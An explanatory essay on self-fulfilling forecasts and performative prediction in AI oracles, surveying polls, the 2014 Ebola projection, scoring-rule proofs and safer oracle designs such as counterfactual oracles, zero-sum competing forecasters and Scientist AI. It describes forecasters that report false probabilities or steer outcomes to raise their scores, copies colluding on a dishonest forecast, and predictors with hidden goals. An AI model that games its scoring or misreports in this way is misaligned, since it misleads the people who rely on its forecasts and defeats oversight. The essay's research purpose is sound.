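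Maxwell then described three further routes. The first begins with that more natural theory. Suppose a predictor builds its forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until every part is plausible. It has learned that a certain machine's predictions always come true, and it expects an important person to consult that machine. If the machine's forecast in the draft differs from what happens, the draft looks implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the outcome. But the new forecast would alter the person's decision, so the predictor has to revise the outcome too. The revisions can stop when the forecast and the outcome agree. The trusted machine might be the predictor itself or a separate one, so removing the predictor's self-awareness doesn't remove the problem.

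When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell conceded that this wasn't certain to happen, because each revision might make one part of the story more plausible and another less so. He still expected a good search method to end at a fixed point, since consistent stories would be among the most plausible.

His second route is the endless self-simulation that he had earlier thought harmless. If a predictor underestimates its computing power, it may simulate a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until the innermost copy crashes. The next copy out predicts what the world would do after a crash. The one outside that predicts what the world would do after hearing that prediction, and so on. Each layer works like one update in the bank example. If the innermost working copy arrived at 0.5, the copy ten layers further out would arrive at 0.116, even though the newspaper had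 not yet published anything.

The third way requires only that users keep asking the same question. Each time, the predictor takes into account how people will respond to its previous answer, and its answers change until asking again produces the same one. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could do the same thing, even if neither has any information about itself. As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the answer.

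Repeated questioning requires only fresh data and people who respond to the predictions, which any widely used forecasting service would have. The other two routes require the machine to construct its forecasts in particular ways. None of the three guarantees a fixed point, because the answers can keep cycling, as in the traffic example.

### Published polls

People have made public forecasts about one another for much longer than machines have, so their record is a partial test. Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of election polls found that there is always a forecast that would prove accurate once published and leave the winner unchanged, but there may also be a second that would prove accurate and change the winner.

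Suppose, for example, that 48% of voters intend to support a candidate, and that she loses three points if a poll puts her behind and gains three if it puts her ahead. If the pollster publishes 48%, she gets 45%, and the poll looks wrong. If the pollster publishes 45%, she gets 45% and loses, though she would have lost without a poll too. If the pollster publishes 51%, she gets 51% and wins. A pollster could publish 51% by accident, through an ordinary sampling error of three points, and later polls would appear to confirm it.

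This requires voters to move towards the leader, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. In an underdog effect, voters instead move towards whoever is behind. A steady underdog effect leaves only one fixed point, so there is no second accurate poll that could change the winner. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment that found a bandwagon effect, strongest for parties gaining in the polls, and no underdog effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong both effects are.

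Simon's second case requires more than a bandwagon effect. Between two fixed points, the vote has to rise by as much as the published figure does. In the example, raising the poll from 45% to 51% raises the vote by six points. If the vote moved by only one point for every three in the poll, the bandwagon effect would be measurable, but there would be only one accurate figure to publish.

Expectations can also influence an election through officials' decisions. Sempere's collection includes the case of James Comey, the FBI director who wrote to Congress days before the 2016 election to say he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Comey later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor in his decision. This is firmer evidence than the speculation about turnout because it comes from the person who made the decision, but it doesn't show how many votes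 the letter changed.

### The Ebola projection

The best-known Ebola projection of 2014 appears to have helped make itself false. In September of that year, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which extended the trend in Liberia and Sierra Leone, where total cases were doubling about every 20 days. Their model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further action, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to account for unreported cases. According to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), 22,092 cases had been reported by 25 January in those two countries and Guinea combined.

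In *Ebola in West Africa*, Frieden and Damon (2015) call the model key to increasing the speed and scale of the response. Both worked at the CDC, and Damon co-authored the projection, so they were well placed to see its effects but not neutral. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) repeat the view that the projection served as a "call to arms", but also call it a gross overestimate.

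There are several reasons to doubt that the CDC's forecast proved too high mainly because of the response it prompted. Meltzer and colleagues themselves mention that the US government and international organizations had recently announced commitments of help, so at least part of the response came before publication. Funk and colleagues estimated that the number of people each patient infected in one badly affected area of Sierra Leone fell almost steadily from 2.9 in the week beginning 10 August, nearly seven weeks before the CDC published, to 0.6 in early January. The early estimates are very uncertain. They also note that most other forecasts during the epidemic were too high, which suggests that many models shared a weakness.

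Local behaviour probably explains part of that weakness. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes simulations of the outbreak in one Liberian county. A model fitted to the June and July cases, with no change in behaviour, gave at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November in half of its runs. A model that added gradually growing awareness of the disease matched the real outbreak well. People who see their neighbours fall ill can learn to avoid infection without hearing of any projection. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* reports that the epidemic slowed sooner than expected, while the vast majority of people were still susceptible.

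The 1.4 million figure was also conditional. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that their higher numbers would become very unlikely once the planned measures were in place. They also modelled a successful response, and Frieden and Damon report that this version gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases for Liberia by late January, compared with the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) distinguishes projections of this kind, which describe what would follow from a given course of action, from forecasts of what will happen. The projection for an unchecked epidemic could therefore have been right even though the epidemic never reached that size.

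Record and Pershing also simulated an epidemic in which people reduce their contacts in response to a published forecast of its peak. With their chosen settings, reacting to the forecast lowered the peak by about 12%, compared with 8% when people reacted to current infections. If people responded quickly enough, forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, while forecasts that were too low raised it.

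Suppose that the Ebola projection drove the response, and that a more alarming figure always leads to fewer cases. A forecaster who wanted to be right would have had to publish a lower number, one that prompted only enough action to make it true. The forecast would have been accurate, but more people would have caught Ebola than actually did.

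## What accuracy scores reward, and designs for safer oracles

When forecasts affect events, a wrong forecast can get the highest score. A forecaster who wants a high score may therefore want something slightly different from the imagined Ebola forecaster, who wanted to be right.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their highest score from reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if they expect less from any other report. The quadratic score, which is strictly proper, is twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% expects 0.52 points from reporting 60% and 0.44 from reporting 80%. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and developers train language models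 to minimize its negative.

A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson examine what happens to these guarantees when a prediction can influence the outcome.

### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Suppose shops stock more of a new product when a well-known forecaster is optimistic about it. If the forecaster reports a probability p that the product will succeed, the true chance becomes 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). Oesterheld and colleagues use this kind of linear model, and its only fixed point here is 60%. The table shows our own calculations for four possible reports.

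| Report | True chance | Predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |

The expected quadratic score is the sum of the squares of the true probabilities, minus a penalty for error. The sum measures how predictable the outcome is, and it grows as the true chance moves away from 50%. Reporting 80% raises the true chance from 60% to 68%. The forecaster loses 0.029 because the forecast is still wrong but gains 0.045 because the outcome has become easier to predict, and no other report has a higher expected score.

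A report is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score once its own effect is counted. In this model, its error is the strength of the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 50%, or 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the fixed point were two thirds instead of 60%, the best-scoring report would be 100%, although the true chance would be 80%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that honesty is almost never optimal in such cases. Their theorem assumes that the score and the public's response are smooth, and that the response is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution. Then, with probability one, no forecast with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. In the product example, the fixed point could be the best-scoring report only if it happened to be exactly 50%.

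If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, special scoring rules can bring the error as close to zero as the designer wants. But they make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. For the rule in the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, we calculate that with an influence of 0.4 and an error limit of 0.01, a small mistake lowers the expected score about 110 times as much near two thirds as near one half. Halving the error limit raises that ratio to about 12,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule with such a guarantee, this unevenness grows exponentially as the error limit shrinks. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only at the probabilities where accuracy matters most.

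With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. To see how large errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes and found the best-scoring report under the quadratic score for 948 of them, while the other 52 runs took too long. The mean error was 0.100, about what a forecaster would get by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The forecaster's influence was high in these cases, about 0.56 on average by our calculation from their figures, so a less influential forecaster should usually make smaller errors.

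Limiting forecasters to honest reports would not remove the incentive to influence events. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's AI has three honest answers, 10%, 60% and 90%, which score 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. The two extremes score equally, although the bank is probably safe in one and probably fails in the other. If the AI may also be dishonest, we find that its best report is 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and scores 0.892.

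The special two-outcome rules don't solve this either. When there are several fixed points, such a rule always favours either the one with the highest probability or the one with the lowest, depending on how the designer sets it up. If the designer chose the wrong direction, the rule would reward the AI for causing bank runs.

### Training with the outcome held fixed

All these results concern a forecaster that takes its influence into account and uses it to raise its score. Training does not necessarily produce such a forecaster. A report is performatively stable if it is the best report for the outcomes it produces, with those outcomes held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. If the product forecaster publishes 80%, the success rate will be 68%. If it then keeps publishing the latest success rate, its next forecasts will be 68%, 63.2% and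 61.3%, and later ones will continue to approach 60%.

The difference from performative optimality comes down to one term in the derivative. If f(p) is the true chance after a report of p, a slight increase in p changes the expected quadratic score at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2).

The first term is the report's effect on accuracy with the true chance held fixed, and it is zero at the honest report of 60%. The second term is the report's effect on accuracy through changing the true chance. At 60% it equals 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a forecaster who takes it into account will exaggerate. A stop-gradient removes this second term.

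In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson point out that ordinary online training removes the incentive to steer outcomes, even when no one intends it to. This supports Demski's claim about supervised learning. The starting conditions then determine which fixed point the system reaches, as in the bank-run example. Even so, Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

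Other parts of the process can restore the missing term. Policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, would do so, as would a search over training settings that keeps the one with the lowest total error. Suppose a company releases ten versions of a forecaster in ten different cities and keeps the one with the best record. The company would be selecting for influence that improves accuracy, even if every training step ignored that influence. Demski's reply about evolutionary algorithms, that rivals in a shared world all get the same easier questions, doesn't apply here because each version has its own city. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, lists two more ways the problem can return. A model may learn to search for high-scoring answers, or it may learn from historical data and then generalize badly once its answers affect events.

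Honest answers can also be harmful, and sometimes no honest answer exists. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any prediction of 70% or less leaves it at 90%, so every prediction is wrong. Gradient descent would keep moving the prediction back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximized its score would predict exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

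### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle in 2017. Its operators hide some of its answers from everyone, wait for the outcomes and score only those answers, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. This design turns John_Maxwell's suggested remedy, asking what would happen if people ignored the answer, into a training method.

Heitzig objects that anyone reading the resulting answer is not in the world it describes, where nobody has read it. In his version of the founder's company, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. When the founder and her investors read this, the chance falls to about 31%.

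Whether this matters depends on the question. The hospital wants to know what will happen to a patient without extra care. A counterfactual oracle would answer 90%, the patient would get the care, and the risk would fall to 20%. The answer would no longer match the patient's risk, but the hospital would have had the information it needed. The founder wants to know how her company will do once investors have seen the forecast, so the counterfactual answer is no use to her. The method also needs outcomes from cases in which people acted without the oracle's advice, and collecting these may mean forgoing valuable advice.

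### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases, and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do after reading it.

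Their existence theorem covers the case where nothing is known beyond a diagram of the causal links between the forecast, the response and the outcome. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist exactly when fixing the response cuts every connection between the forecast and the outcome. That condition fails if a frightening Covid forecast also makes people stay at home without an official order. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster could still push the diner towards a cheap dish by predicting a disappointing meal.

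Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an accuracy score may reward a different one. Boeken and colleagues describe a highway, Route A, where traffic jams are hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to the more predictable Route B. The forecast for Route B scores well, and nobody tests the one for Route A. In the hospital example, the best-scoring pair of forecasts is a 90% risk without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster gets a quadratic score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for telling the truth about both risks.

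Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people respond, no useful rule that scores a forecast against a single outcome guarantees honesty even about the option people choose. Their proof uses a case in which people choose the less predictable option whenever the forecast is correct, so the forecaster has to lie to be scored on the more predictable one.

One of their two remedies applies when a known decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast result. The forecaster receives a payment equal to the decision-maker's benefit, plus a small bonus for accuracy about the chosen option. If the bonus is smaller than the gap in value between any two options, the forecaster can't gain by recommending a worse one. The decision-maker has to be able to state what counts as a benefit and how large that gap is. The remedy also has an important drawback for an oracle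 AI, because it gives the system a stake in what happens.

The other remedy removes predictability from the score. In the product example, the forecaster would be scored only on the penalty for error, which is zero for a forecast of 60% and positive for any other. The person paying the forecaster doesn't know the true chance, but can estimate the penalty without bias by observing at least two outcomes for each option under the same forecast. That makes the method better suited to traffic than to a presidential election. It also doesn't break ties, since all three honest forecasts in the bank-run example would have a penalty of zero.

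### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one of them makes the world more predictable, all their accuracy scores rise and the gain cancels out, so a forecaster can get a higher reward than the others only by being more accurate.

Suppose two forecasters both tell the hospital that extra care leads to a 95% risk of death. The hospital withholds the care, and their payments are zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care, because it has committed to using the more favourable forecast for each option. Using the quadratic score, we calculate that the honest forecaster gains 1.125 and the other loses the same amount, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that under this arrangement the decision-maker always ends up with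 its preferred option, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

To test the idea, Hudson built a toy environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the best predicted results. The training deliberately let models learn from how their predictions affected that choice. Models trained without a zero-sum score became the most accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner and at a lower level than with zero-sum training.

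A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than blocking the model from learning through its effect on the choice. The differences were statistically significant, but the environment was very small and each prediction was about only one decision.

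The proofs also assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their payments. If two copies of one model shared some other aim, they could both give the same dishonest forecast and each receive zero, the same payment they would get if both were honest. Competition removes the reward for steering, but it protects less against an inner optimizer that has its own reason to steer.

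### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to prevent such aims from forming. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency in terms of how much a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. It proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor treats its own published answer as an outside intervention. Someone can ask it, "If you announced a 10% chance of a bank run, how likely would a run be?" It can answer this for any figure and isn't required to pick one. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for figures that would still be right after publication and chooses among them by written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, it would presumably publish 10%. If no figure would still be right, the scaffold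 can publish the one that comes closest, and it withholds any answer whose predicted harm is too high.

This moves the choice between self-fulfilling prophecies out of the trained network, but somebody still has to write the criteria. Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of probabilities, calculated by a fixed rule that leaves nothing to choose. His smallest self-consistent set for the founder's company includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the calculation starts from the 40% chance that applies when the oracle reports nothing. Another version, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9, doesn't favour any of the three prophecies, but a founder may not learn much from it. People still have to decide which version to use.

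Bengio and colleagues offer a bound on the risk that a predictor has dangerous hidden goals. Among all possible predictors with a given level of training error, some share would be dangerous. Let R be the largest that share could be at any level of error, and let C be the most that training could multiply it. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. As an illustration, if one in a million possible predictors were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times as common, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but don't measure either. They reason that serious harm requires a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements, which is rare among possible predictors, and that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

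The argument covers harms that need many such errors or very large ones. It may not cover the agent in Vanessa Kosoy's example, which predicts accurately until a single well-chosen answer is enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, honest mistakes and groups of interacting predictors from their guarantee.

Each training run uses fixed data, but the outcomes of published answers may enter the data for a later version. Successive versions could therefore go through a slow form of the retraining loop in the bank example. The design partly defends against this, because if a predictor has correctly learned how people respond to its answers, it should not treat those responses as independent evidence.

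*AI Safety* (2026) describes using the predictor to supervise other AI systems. When an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer allows the patch only if they fall within safety limits. Nearly every prediction in this role affects what happens next, and when a patch is blocked, nobody finds out whether the alarm was false.
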